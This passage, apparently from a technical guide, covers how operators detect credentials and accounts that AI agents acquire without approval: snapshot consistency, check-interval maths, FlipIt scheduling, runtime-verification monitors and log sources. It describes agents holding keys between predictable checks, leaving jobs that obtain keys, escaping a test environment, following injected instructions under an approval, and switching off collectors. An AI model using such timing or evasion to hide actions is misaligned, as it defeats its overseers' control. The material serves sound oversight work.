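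Sometimes the operator can choose a stable property to test. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give overload as an example of a property that is not stable. A job that overloads a machine at 15:00 may be idle a minute later. By contrast, a task that has exceeded its $1,500 budget stays over budget unless someone issues a refund or raises the limit.

### When services will not pass markers

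An operator can add markers to its own software but can't make a cloud provider or an outside company forward them. The three common substitutes each have a drawback.

The simplest method is to read all the services twice, finishing the first pass before starting the second, and accept the result only if the two passes match. In the token example, the first pass finds nothing and the second finds the token in B, so the program makes a third. The third matches the second, and the program raises the alarm.

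However, comparing only the contents isn't safe. Suppose an agent keeps moving the token between A and B. At 16:00 the token is in A while the program reads B. The agent moves it to B at 16:01, and the program reads A at 16:02, completing the first pass. The agent moves the token back to A at 16:03, and the program starts the second pass by reading B at 16:04. The agent moves the token to B again at 16:05, and the program reads A at 16:06. Both passes found two empty stores, so they match, although the token existed throughout.

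Giving each store a version number that goes up with every change solves this. B's number then rises by two between 16:00 and 16:04, so the two passes no longer match. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, explains that if all the contents and version numbers match across the two passes, those exact contents were present together at some time between them. This is an advantage over the Chandy–Lamport algorithm, which can return a state that never occurred.

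But the passes may never match if changes keep coming. Aspnes describes a remedy in which every process that writes a value first takes its own snapshot and leaves it for slower readers to use. A company can hardly ask its cloud provider to do that, but it can compare fewer values. Atreya, Mittal and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient detection of a locally stable predicate in a distributed system*, compare only the values that a test depends on, and look for conditions in which those values stop changing once the condition is true. The choice of values matters. For example, a running total of spending changes every minute, so two readings of it will seldom agree, but the answer to "is the total over budget?" changes once and then stays the same.

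Atreya and colleagues prove that the readings within a pass need no coordination, as long as the second pass starts only after the first has finished. Once such a condition has become true, two further passes are enough to detect it. Instead of version numbers, they use a mark on each value, which a process sets when the value changes and clears when it records the value. But they assume that processes keep a log of the messages they send and receive, which the program can use to work out what is in transit. Without these logs, the method can miss items in transit. A token that sits in a mail queue for an hour is in neither store, so both passes over the stores will miss it, and the operator would have to read the queue as well.

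Version numbers can also mislead. Aspnes warns that a counter that restarts from zero after reaching its maximum may return to the same value after enough changes. Similarly, a "last modified" time that records only whole seconds doesn't show a later change within the same second. If a database keeps several copies of its data and lets them disagree for a while, both passes may read the same out-of-date copy and match. Even the Chandy–Lamport algorithm is awkward for such a database, according to *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025), partly because each copy would record its own version of every object. The paper's method takes a first snapshot at one copy and then brings it up to date with the rest of the system.

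Another substitute is to ask every service what it contained at one agreed time, such as 15:00:00. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* gives such a protocol for synchronous systems, and it records a state that actually occurred. Separate companies have separate clocks, so their combined snapshot is consistent if the clocks disagree by less than the shortest time a message takes to travel between the services. A message sent after 15:00:00 on the sender's clock then can't arrive before 15:00:00 on the receiver's. Well-kept clocks can meet this condition. Aspnes reports that his computer estimated its clock to be 289 microseconds off its time server's, less than a tenth of the round-trip time to another machine on the local network. A clock that is two minutes wrong would make the snapshot unreliable, possibly with no sign of the error in the snapshot itself.

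Many services can report only their current contents. For those, the operator can rebuild a past state from logs by starting with a saved list and applying every logged change up to the chosen time. *A Theoretical Study of DBLog* (2026) sets out when this is exact for a single database. Replaying a certified part of the log gives the state of a chosen set of records at a chosen position, and the result can be carried forward to later positions. The study states that this does not give a consistent picture across all processes, so an operator who rebuilds both A and B still has to make the two states consistent with each other. If B's rebuilt state includes the token's arrival but A's does not include its sending, the operator has to replay more of A's log.

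A rebuilt state is also late, because the operator has to wait for slow log entries. More seriously, like a continuous monitor's verdict, it can only be as accurate as the log. If the service doesn't log a certain kind of change or has deleted older entries, the rebuilt state will be wrong, with no sign of an error.

The connection between two regions where a company runs scanners may fail. *Complete CALM* (2026), a theoretical study of when distributed programs need to coordinate, shows that each region can then still record a consistent snapshot, but that the two snapshots may not fit into one order of events. One may contain a new key but not a new scheduled job, while the other contains the job but not the key. The paper proves that no system can both stay available on each side of the split and guarantee that all its snapshots fit into a single order. The operator therefore shouldn't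 dismiss an alarm from one region just because a clean result from the other seems newer.

### Contradictory readings

The readings in a snapshot sometimes contradict each other. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), which describes a gateway that controls which of an agent's proposed actions may run, treats a snapshot as representing every outside state compatible with it. No state is compatible with a contradictory snapshot, so a program that checks whether all compatible states are safe would find no unsafe ones and report that they are all safe. The gateway rejects contradictory snapshots instead.

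A scan should report "unknown" when its readings conflict or a service times out. If the program instead treats a failed request as an empty list, it will find nothing unapproved, and the operator will see a clean result for a service the program never read.

### Gaps in the inventory

The same reasoning applies to places that nobody reads. If the scan leaves out service C, it can't rule out an unapproved account there, however carefully the program reads everything else. Markers and version numbers don't help, because they only make the readings of known places consistent with one another.

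Accounts the company doesn't know about are the hardest gap to measure. An agent that can receive email can sign up for a hosting service the company has never used, and the company can't request a list of what the agent has there because it doesn't know which service to ask. It has to look for indirect evidence, such as confirmation emails, card payments, the agent's transcripts, and network records of the addresses the agent contacted.

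Two such sources can give a rough estimate of how many accounts are still missing, using a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose network records show 20 outside accounts and payment records show 15, with 12 accounts in both. The payment records contain 12 of the 20 accounts in the network records, or 60%. If they contain the same share of all accounts, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. The two sources together contain 23, so about two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the sources are independent, and it is probably too low because some accounts are likely to be missing from both. For example, a free account that the agent opened through an approved website would leave no payment and no unusual address.

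With other outside services, the company knows that the account exists but can't read its details. A supplier may have given the agent a guest login whose permissions only the supplier's administrators can see. The company can ask for a list of those permissions and record who supplied it and when, but it can't check the list, which may be weeks old. A scan of stored keys is also incomplete, because *Always-On Agents* counts device-access grants and live handles, such as connections that are already open, as part of an agent's authority. The survey also found almost no work on auditing which credential permitted which effect. An operator who discovers an unexplained account may therefore have no record of which key was behind it or which other accounts that key made possible.

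The agent may also know secrets. If the bug-fixing agent opened a configuration file at 14:20 and saw a database password, the password may now be in its transcript, its notes or a message to another agent. The database's list of users doesn't show who knows their passwords. The operator can search the transcripts and notes for the exact password, but the search will miss a copy that the agent encoded or split into parts.

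"The agent has seen this password" is a stable property in the strict sense, so deleting data can't undo it, and no scan can show that the agent doesn't know the password. The practical response is to use file permissions and access logs to identify every secret the agent may have read, and to replace them all. The operator can then test that the database rejects the old password.

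## Choosing how often to check

A clean snapshot doesn't show what happens after the scan starts, so the operator has to keep taking new ones. Let T be the interval between checks. A shorter T exposes an unapproved key sooner but uses more resources. The right T depends mainly on how long the dangerous state lasts, how much harm it does while undetected, and whether the agent can tell when the next check is due.

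### States that last until a check finds them

Suppose an agent acquires a key at a random moment, and checks run at a fixed interval T and are certain to find it. The wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from zero to T, so the mean detection delay is T/2 and the maximum is T. With daily checks, the delay is 12 hours on average and 24 at worst, plus the time the scan takes to raise the alarm.

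Reliability engineers use the same arithmetic for hidden failures, such as a safety valve that sticks without anyone noticing until it is needed. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives half the inspection interval, T/2, as the approximate mean time between a failure and its detection under periodic inspection. Engineers who apply IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, use this half-interval to plan proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal hidden faults. If a valve fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average and is tested every year, it is out of order for about half a year per century, or 0.5% of the time.

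Real checks sometimes miss. If each one finds the key with probability q, independently of the others, the operator needs 1/q checks on average. The first comes after T/2 on average and each further one adds T, so the mean delay is

T/2 + (1/q − 1)T = T(1/q − 1/2).

If daily checks detect the dangerous state only half the time, the average delay before detection is 24 × (2 − 0.5) = 36 hours. The delay also no longer has a maximum, because any number of checks in a row can miss the state.

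The formula favours quick, frequent checks over slow, thorough ones. A perfect daily check has a mean delay of 12 hours, while an hourly check that misses nine times out of ten has a mean delay of 1 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.5 hours. This holds only if the misses are independent.

Some dangerous states eventually become obvious even without a check, like the failures treated in *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed*. Suppose the symptom appears after a time S that is shorter than the interval T between checks. With probability S/T, a check finds the state first, after S/2 on average. Otherwise, the symptom reveals it after S. The mean delay before detection is therefore S − S²/(2T). The processing job that an agent left running on Monday evening exceeded its budget 43 hours later. A weekly check of running jobs would reduce the mean delay for such a job only from 43 hours to 37.5,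 whereas a daily check would reduce it to 12.

### States that end before the next check

If a state begins at a random moment and lasts for a time L that is shorter than the interval T between checks, the probability that a check catches it is L/T. For example, a daily check has a 2/24 chance, or 8.3%, of catching an access key that exists for two hours.

Not all keys last equally long. A common model is the exponential lifetime, in which a state is as likely to end in the next minute as in any other minute, however long it has already lasted. Let m be the rate at which such states end, so that their mean lifetime is 1/m. A state that begins u hours before the next check survives until then with probability e^(−mu). Averaging this over all values of u from 0 to T gives the probability that a check catches the state:

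(1 − e^(−mT))/(mT).

For a mean lifetime of two hours, m is 0.5 per hour, and daily checks again catch 8.3%. But checks every two hours would catch every key that lasts exactly two hours and only 63% of keys that last two hours on average, because many of these last much less than two hours. To catch 95% of them, the operator would have to check about every 12 minutes.

### The cheapest interval

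In the 1960s, the mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan studied how to balance the cost of inspections against the cost of failures that stay hidden. The simplest version needs three numbers. Let c be the cost of one check, a the number of dangerous acquisitions per day, and h the harm that each one does per day until someone finds it. The operator makes 1/T checks a day, at a cost of c/T. Each acquisition goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the expected harm per day is ahT/2. The total is

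c/T + ahT/2.

Lengthening T lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + ah/2, is zero:

T = √(2c/(ah)).

Suppose each check costs $5, mostly for staff time spent on doubtful results. The agents make one dangerous acquisition every 100 days (a = 0.01), and each does $10,000 of harm a day. Then T = √(10/100) = 0.316 days, or about 7.6 hours.

| Interval | Mean delay | Chance of catching a 2-hour state | Checks, per day | Expected harm, per day | Total, per day |
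|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 100% | $1,440 | $0.17 | $1,440 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | $120 | $2.08 | $122 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 50% | $30 | $8.33 | $38 |
| 7.6 hours | 3.8 hours | 26% | $15.81 | $15.81 | $32 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 8.3% | $5 | $50 | $55 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.2% | $0.71 | $350 | $351 |

The harm column covers only states that last until a check finds them. An operator who also worries about keys that expire after two hours has a reason to check more often than the formula suggests.

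Nobody knows a or h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in their estimates. If the true rate of acquisitions is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a minimax solution, which keeps the worst case as small as possible, for an operator who does not know the probability of failure. The square root also limits the benefit of cheaper checks. If a program made the comparison for five cents and called a person only when something differed, each check would cost a hundredth as much, but the interval would shorten only by a factor of ten, to about 46 minutes.

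Checks should be more frequent if they can miss the dangerous state. If each check detects it with probability q, the T/2 in the harm term becomes T(1/q − 1/2), and the best interval is T = √(c/(ah(1/q − 1/2))), or about 4.4 hours when q is 1/2. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can miss a failure and take time to carry out.

The checks can also be unevenly spaced. *Optimum Checking Schedules* describes them by a density, the number of checks per unit of time, which can vary. Suppose an agent works from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, and can acquire things only during those hours. If it still averages 0.01 acquisitions a day over the whole week, the rate during its 40 working hours is 4.2 times higher, and the best interval is 3.7 hours. Checks at 13:00 and 17:00 on working days are close to this. They cost $50 a week and leave about $58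 of expected harm, a total of about $108, compared with $221 for checks every 7.6 hours around the clock. The saving disappears if a job that the agent scheduled can create a key at 02:00, so the operator should keep an occasional check at night.

### When the agent can predict the checks

Unlike a stuck valve, an agent might learn when checks happen. It could find the schedule in a configuration file, or notice a request for the list of keys every midnight in the cloud provider's log. A daily check has an 8.3% chance of catching a key that exists for two hours starting at a random time. If the agent creates the key at 00:05 and deletes it at 02:05, that chance falls to zero, even if it does this every night. The agent could even hold a key from 00:05 to 23:55 each day without the check detecting it.

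Scheduled checks can repeatedly miss a state even when nobody intends to hide it. If a nightly backup creates a temporary login at 01:00 and deletes it at 02:00, a midnight check will miss it every time because the backup and the check both run on fixed schedules.

The usual remedy is to check at random times. In a Poisson schedule, the chance of a check is the same in every minute, whatever has happened before. A program can approximate one by drawing a random number each minute and running the check with probability 1/1,440, which gives one check a day on average. If T is now the average interval, the probability that at least one check falls within a state of length L is

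1 − e^(−L/T).

Random checks that average one a day have an 8.0% chance of catching an agent that holds a key for two hours. This is only 0.3 percentage points lower than with a fixed schedule that the agent cannot predict, and random timing prevents the agent from choosing a safe time. If the agent holds a key for two hours every night for 30 nights, random checks have a 92% chance of catching it at least once.

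Random checks take longer than evenly spaced ones to find states that last. The mean delay is T instead of T/2, because an acquisition is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With an average of one check a day, the mean delay is 24 hours, and 5% of delays exceed three days. In the cost example, the best average interval becomes √(c/(ah)), or 5.4 hours, and the total cost rises from $32 to $45 a day.

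One compromise is to make a single check at a random time within each day. The mean delay is then 14 hours and the maximum just under 48. But an agent that notices today's check knows no other will come before midnight. A Poisson schedule avoids this weakness because the time of one check doesn't help predict the time of the next.

Randomness isn't needed if the operator can check at intervals shorter than the state lasts. Fixed checks every two hours, or 12 times a day, will find a key that the agent needs for longer than two hours, even if the agent knows the timetable. Random checks would have to run 36 times a day to have a 95% chance of finding a key that the agent needs for two hours.

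### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a contest of this kind as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither knows who is in control until they move. A player's score is the fraction of time they spend in control minus the penalties for their moves, averaged over time.

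Suppose both players move at fixed intervals from random starting points. The attacker moves at rate α₁, and the defender moves at rate α₀, at least as often. The defender's score is

1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀,

where k₀ is the cost of a defender's move, measured in the time in control that is worth the same amount. The middle term is the share of time lost to the attacker, half a defender's interval for each attack. The score is highest when the defender's interval, 1/α₀, equals √(2k₀/α₁). Putting k₀ = c/h and α₁ = a turns this into √(2c/(ah)), the same interval that minimised the cost of checking.

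The match with FlipIt depends on ignoring the time it takes to respond to an alarm. A move in FlipIt takes back control at once, as a password reset does, but a check only finds the extra key, and harm continues until someone deletes it. If the operator's staff take six hours to act on an alarm, those six hours add to the detection delay, and checking more often will not shorten them.

The trade-off between fixed and random schedules also appears in the game. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the attacker doesn't observe the defender's moves, a fixed interval with a random start beats every schedule of independently drawn random intervals with the same average rate. But if the attacker learns, on each move, exactly when the defender last moved, a fixed interval lets the attacker move immediately after the defender every time and keep control almost permanently. Against such an attacker,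 the defender does better with exponentially distributed intervals (a Poisson schedule), because the time of the last move no longer helps the attacker. The attacker's best response is then to move at fixed intervals or not at all.

The defender's best score depends on the penalty each player takes per move. With exponentially distributed intervals between moves, it was 0.13 when the penalties were equal and 0.75 when the attacker's was four times the defender's. In simulations, a fixed pause after each move followed by a random wait raised these scores to 0.16 and 0.86. Copying the pause is risky for an operator, because an agent that notices a check is then guaranteed a period without another one.

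Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, applied the game to company practice. They criticised the common rule of changing passwords every 90 days, because an attacker can learn the timetable, and recommended random intervals instead. They also estimated how often a company with 10,000 authentication keys should replace them to make theft unprofitable, assuming that stealing all the keys costs the attacker $10,000 and that each stolen key earns $4 a year. If the attacker can learn when replacements happen, the company has to replace the keys every three months, at a cost of $4 per key per year. If the schedule is secret, replacing them every six months is enough, which costs $2 per key per year. The inputs are rough estimates, but the halving of the cost comes from the game itself.

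This kind of deterrence works only if each attempt takes the opponent some effort or resources. The bug-fixing agent created its access key within seconds and with almost no effort, so no schedule of checks would have deterred it. Hiding the checks from the agent still helps. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, models regular defensive checks as happening at a fixed interval after a random start, but an agent that knows the interval and observes one check can predict the rest. Bowers and colleagues suggest making audit requests look like ordinary traffic. An operator can also keep records of the checks where the agent cannot read them.

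### Harm that grows, and harm done in minutes

The cost formula assumes that each acquisition does the same harm every day. That assumption is wrong when one key gives access to others. According to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, an attack at the security company Barracuda began with one unused cloud key and reached about 10 cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

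Suppose the number of accounts rises steadily at that pace, from one to ten in 44 hours, and each account does h = $10,000 of harm a day. The harm rate after t days is then h(1 + rt), with r = 4.9 per day. A delay of D days costs h(D + rD²/2), and averaging over delays from 0 to T gives h(T/2 + rT²/6). The expected harm per acquisition is about $13,200 with daily checks and $436,000 with weekly checks, compared with $5,000 and $35,000 if harm is constant. The cheapest interval falls only from 7.6 hours to 5.7, because access spreads little in so short a time. Constant harm is therefore a reasonable approximation for an operator who checks every few hours, but a dangerous one if checks are weekly. Access can also spread faster than this, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where the spread took about 13 hours.

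The formula does worse when most of the harm happens at the start. Several cases from 2026 show how quickly attackers can do harm. Many of these attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks on a system. Its author published it in July for authorised security testing, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

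In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November, an agent searched public code on GitHub and found a leaked client secret, a password that an application uses to log in. It signed in to the victim's cloud as that application, and five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from the vault where the victim kept its other secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, and that it succeeded about 28 seconds later with the right one. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes is the time for one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on the ARTEX tool, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

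Elastic's eight-minute figure is an average across 27 confirmed cases of infostealers, which are programs that collect saved passwords and login sessions. It covers the time from infection until attackers logged in with what they had stolen, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*. The time from theft to login was shorter, because the theft came after the infection.

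With checks every 7.6 hours, the chance that one falls within a given five minutes is 1.1%, and within a given eight minutes 1.8%. To be sure of finding a new key within five minutes, the operator would have to check at least every five minutes, and more often to leave time for revoking it. At $5 a check and one acquisition every 100 days, a five-minute interval is the cheapest only if each acquisition does about $83 million of harm a day. Faster checks of the key list might not have helped in Microsoft's case, because the leaked secret belonged to a genuine application and so would have been on the victim's authorised list.

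Snapshot checks are better suited to a slower attack that Microsoft described. The attacker gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. In that time, the attacker added a new credential to an application and gave it the role of Global Administrator, which controls the whole account. Neither the credential nor the role would have been on an authorised list. If both remained in place, an hourly check would have found each about 30 minutes after it appeared, on average.

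None of these timings come from an operator's own agents. The bug-fixing agent's leftover key probably does far less harm per day than a stolen login, because the agent might never use the key again, while an attacker steals a login to use it. In the closest case, a security researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS. The researcher had not intended this, and WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the agent's requests.

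Long-lived keys are common as well. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. For secrets that stay usable for years, even infrequent checks make a large difference. A company that searched public code for its own keys once a month would find a newly leaked one after about two weeks on average.

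## Following events as they happen

A continuous monitor follows events, so it can detect a key that appears and disappears between two snapshot checks. When an event arrives, the monitor updates a small stored state and returns one of three verdicts on the rule: violated, satisfied or not yet decided. The stored state summarises everything relevant so far, so the monitor never has to reread the history.

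Computer scientists call this runtime verification. It examines only the run in progress, so it works even on systems that nobody can fully describe, such as an agent built on a language model. Model checking, by contrast, needs a complete description of the program because it examines every run the program could have.

### Three verdicts

A rule usually concerns the whole of a run, but a monitor has only the beginning of it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore defined each verdict by what could still happen. Let u be the events so far and φ the rule. The verdict is:

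- violated, if no continuation of u satisfies φ
- satisfied, if every continuation of u satisfies φ
- not yet decided, in all other cases

Their example is a program that must not start a parallel thread until it has finished initialising, written ¬spawn U init, where U means "until". Starting a thread first violates the rule, while finishing initialisation first satisfies it, whatever happens later. Until one of these events occurs, either answer from a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would be misleading. The same form fits a rule that the bug-fixing agent must not run the customer export until a developer approves it.

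Both definite verdicts are final because they hold for every possible future, and the monitor reaches them at the first event that settles the matter. Bauer and colleagues showed how to turn a formula automatically into such a monitor, a finite-state machine that stores only its current state and updates it as each event arrives. In the worst case, the number of states grows like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n, which is about four billion when n is 5. But almost all the monitors they built from a standard collection of rule patterns had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

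### Rules that no finite observation can settle

For some rules, a monitor returns "not yet decided" however long it runs. One such rule is "the agent eventually deletes every key it creates". The monitor can never report a violation, because there is always more time to delete a key, and it can never report that the rule is satisfied, because the agent could always create another. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that has to reach its destination and leave it infinitely often.

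*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The method guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. But the guarantee doesn't cover when the prediction becomes correct, so an operator can't tell whether the current one already is.

For keys, a deadline is more useful. A rule might require the agent to delete every key within five minutes of finishing its task. The agent violates that rule if any key still works when the five minutes are up. *Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines the three verdicts for timed rules too. A monitor for such a rule needs a clock among its inputs, because the deadline can pass without any new event.

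A monitor may be able to reach a verdict on a rule at first but not later. Suppose a rule requires either that a developer approve the task before it starts or that someone keep reviewing the agent's keys forever. Approval would satisfy the rule. If the task starts without approval, only the endless reviews can satisfy it, and no later event can show whether they will continue forever. Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a run an "ugly" prefix when it rules out any later verdict in this way.

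*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which policies a mechanism can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism has no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, and any violation shows at a definite step. An example is "The agent never obtains a key that is not on the authorised list."

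The policy must also apply to each run by itself. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives information flow as a counterexample. Suppose the agent has read a database password and then sends an email that does not contain it. The email's wording could still reveal something about the password, but detecting this would require a comparison with runs in which the password was different. A monitor can enforce a stricter substitute, such as "no email after reading a password", but this also blocks harmless messages.

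### One rule in full

Take the rule that no credential issued to the agent may stay valid after its task ends. Three kinds of event matter:

- issued(k, t): the agent receives credential k for task t
- removed(k): credential k stops working, through deletion, deactivation or expiry
- ended(t): task t ends

The formula is

□ ∀t ∀k ¬(♦ ended(t) ∧ (¬removed(k) S issued(k, t))).

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀ means "for every", and ♦ means "now or at some earlier moment". A S B, read "A since B", holds if B happened at some point and A has held at every step after it. The last bracket describes a credential that the agent received for task t and that nothing has removed since. The whole formula means that once a task has ended, none of its credentials work.

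*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for agents. One of its rules, □ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a)), requires that every destructive action was approved earlier.

The monitor stores a set V of valid credentials, each paired with its task, and a set F of finished tasks. When the agent receives credential k for task t, the monitor adds the pair (k, t) to V. When k stops working, the monitor deletes every pair that contains k. When t ends, the monitor adds t to F. The rule is violated as soon as V contains a pair whose task is in F.

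The finite-state machines of Bauer and colleagues use a list of propositions fixed in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which keys an agent will obtain, so the monitor has to track a set of keys that can grow. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing program that monitors formulas with variables such as k and t.

We will call the task in the bug-fixing example T. Suppose the company also gives the agent an approved token, D1, for a test database. The agent creates the access key K3 at 14:07, as before, and an administrator deletes it at 15:05. A job the agent left running then obtains another key, K4.

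| Time | Event | Credentials in V | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | issued(D1, T) | D1 | Not yet decided |
| 14:07 | issued(K3, T) | D1, K3 | Not yet decided |
| 14:26 | removed(D1) | K3 | Not yet decided |
| 14:30 | ended(T) | K3 | Violated |
| 15:05 | removed(K3) | None | Violated |
| 15:20 | issued(K4, T) | K4 | Violated |

The alarm comes at 14:30, 23 minutes after the agent acquired K3, because the agent could still have deleted it before then. A second monitor that compared each new credential with the authorised list would raise the alarm at 14:07. The end-of-task rule is still useful because it would also catch the approved token D1 if nobody had removed it.

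After 15:05 the verdict still shows that the rule was broken during this run, which will always be true, while the empty set shows that no known credential still works. An operator needs both pieces of information, and how long the alarm should stay on is a separate decision. The last event shows why the formula uses ♦ ended(t), since a monitor that examined V only at 14:30 would have no reason to react to K4.

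The verdict for this task can never be "satisfied" while something could still issue the agent a credential for it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that also uses a model of the system it observes. Suppose the model includes that the provider has permanently closed the identity the agent used for T. If V has also been empty since the task ended, no possible continuation breaks the rule, so the monitor can return "satisfied" and stop.

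The monitor's verdict can be wrong if a credential expires without a log entry or if events arrive out of order. To handle expiry, the monitor has to record each credential's expiry time and remove the credential from V at that time. Events that arrive out of order can cause false alarms. Suppose the agent deletes K3 at 14:29 and finishes its task at 14:30, but the cloud provider's log does not deliver the deletion entry until 14:34. The agent's own software reports the end of the task immediately, so the monitor wrongly reports a violation at 14:30. It can avoid this by waiting for the log to catch up and sorting events by when they occurred, but this also delays every correct alarm.

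### Blocking before the act and reporting after it

A monitor can either intercept the agent's calls before they run, which lets it block them, or read records of what has already happened. When the monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* blocks a call, it returns an explanation so the agent can try another way.

Such a monitor could also enforce the end-of-task rule. When the agent asks to close the task at 14:30, the monitor would revoke everything in V before letting the task close. But it can refuse or delay only events that need its permission. If the agent's process crashes, the task ends without a request, and the monitor can only report what is left in V and start cleaning up.

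A block also has to come early enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, such as an email from a stranger. Hidden instructions cannot make such an agent reveal anything that the plan itself would not, provided the monitor permanently withdraws the tools they could misuse by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. If the monitor waits until the agent has read the email and then a secret, the agent can send the secret before the tools are withdrawn. Withdrawing the sending tool also prevents the agent from answering the email.

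Dongol checked the proofs by machine and applied the method to 25 small example agents, none of them live. The proof allows each hidden instruction to cause one call, and it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call. The bug-fixing agent is one of these, although early withdrawal may still help there.

Approvals can fail in a similar way. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval permits the agent's next message whatever it contains. The agent follows a hidden instruction and sends private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. An approval for a new key should therefore name the key's exact permissions and expiry date, and it should work only once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites work showing that an agent can carry out one approved action several times when it retries a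 step or resumes after a crash. The paper recommends counting the uses of each approval in a store outside the agent's prompt.

Reporting events after they happen leaves little time to act. Kekatos and colleagues applied general rules to 1,931 recorded successful attacks. The rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call. A monitor that receives events five minutes late would usually lose that lead, though it could still find a key the attack left behind.

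### Where the events come from

No single source covers every event in a credential's lifecycle. The table compares five observation points, using AWS's documented delivery times for the cloud and network logs.

| Observation point | What it records | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call gateway | Each call the agent requests, with its arguments | None, since it acts before the call runs | What a script does once it is running; access that bypasses the gateway |
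| Operating-system events | Programs that start, with their commands; file changes, if switched on | Until the operator's next query | Requests made inside a running program; machines without the collector |
| Cloud audit log | Requests to the provider, with the time and identity | About 5 minutes on average | Other providers; kinds of event that are not switched on |
| Network flow log | Addresses, ports and amounts of data | Up to 10 minutes to group the traffic, then 5 to 10 to deliver it | The content of the traffic |
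| The model's written reasoning | Plans and reasons the model states | None, if the monitor reads it before the call runs | Whatever the model leaves out or misreports |

How much a gateway records depends on how the agent creates K3. If the agent calls a key-creation tool, the gateway receives the request and its arguments, though the operator may still have to add a check on those arguments. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all control which tools an agent may use but don't check the arguments of individual calls by default. If the agent instead writes a Python script that requests the key, the gateway may receive only the command to run the script. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* acknowledges this weakness, since nobody can model in advance every script an agent might write.

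On the machine itself, osquery, an open-source tool that presents a computer's state as database tables, provides both snapshots and event records. Its *processes* table lists the programs running at the time of the query. Its *process_events* table records each program that has started, using events that osquery collects from the operating system and stores until the operator queries them. Suppose the operator queries both tables every 60 seconds and the script runs for two seconds. Each run of the script then has a 2/60 chance, or 3.3%, of appearing in *processes*. It will appear in *process_events* up to a minute late, if the operator has turned on event collection and osquery has not dropped entries under heavy load.

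Neither table shows that the script created a key. If a program that was already running requests the key, there is no new process event. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could also switch the collector off, so the operator should treat a sudden stop in events as an alarm.

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records the creation of an access key no matter which program requested it, because only AWS can issue one. According to AWS's documentation, CloudTrail delivers entries an average of about five minutes after the request, though AWS doesn't guarantee that time. The entry for K3 would typically arrive at about 14:12.

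By default, CloudTrail logs management events, such as creating or deleting a key, but not data events, such as reading a file in cloud storage. With these defaults, an operator could follow K3 from creation to deletion without learning which files anyone read with it. If the log entry has the developer's name on it, the monitor also can't link the entry to task T.

Network records arrive later and contain less. AWS's VPC Flow Logs group up to 10 minutes of traffic into one entry by default, but the operator can shorten this to one minute. Delivery then takes about 5 minutes to AWS's log service or about 10 to its file storage. Creating a key, listing keys and deleting one all appear as traffic to the same provider. The logs also leave out traffic to the internal address from which AWS's virtual machines fetch temporary credentials, so they would not show one common way for an agent to obtain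 access. Network monitoring is better at catching activity that nobody expected. A firewall revealed the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining, and a connection to an unfamiliar hosting company may be the first sign of an account there.

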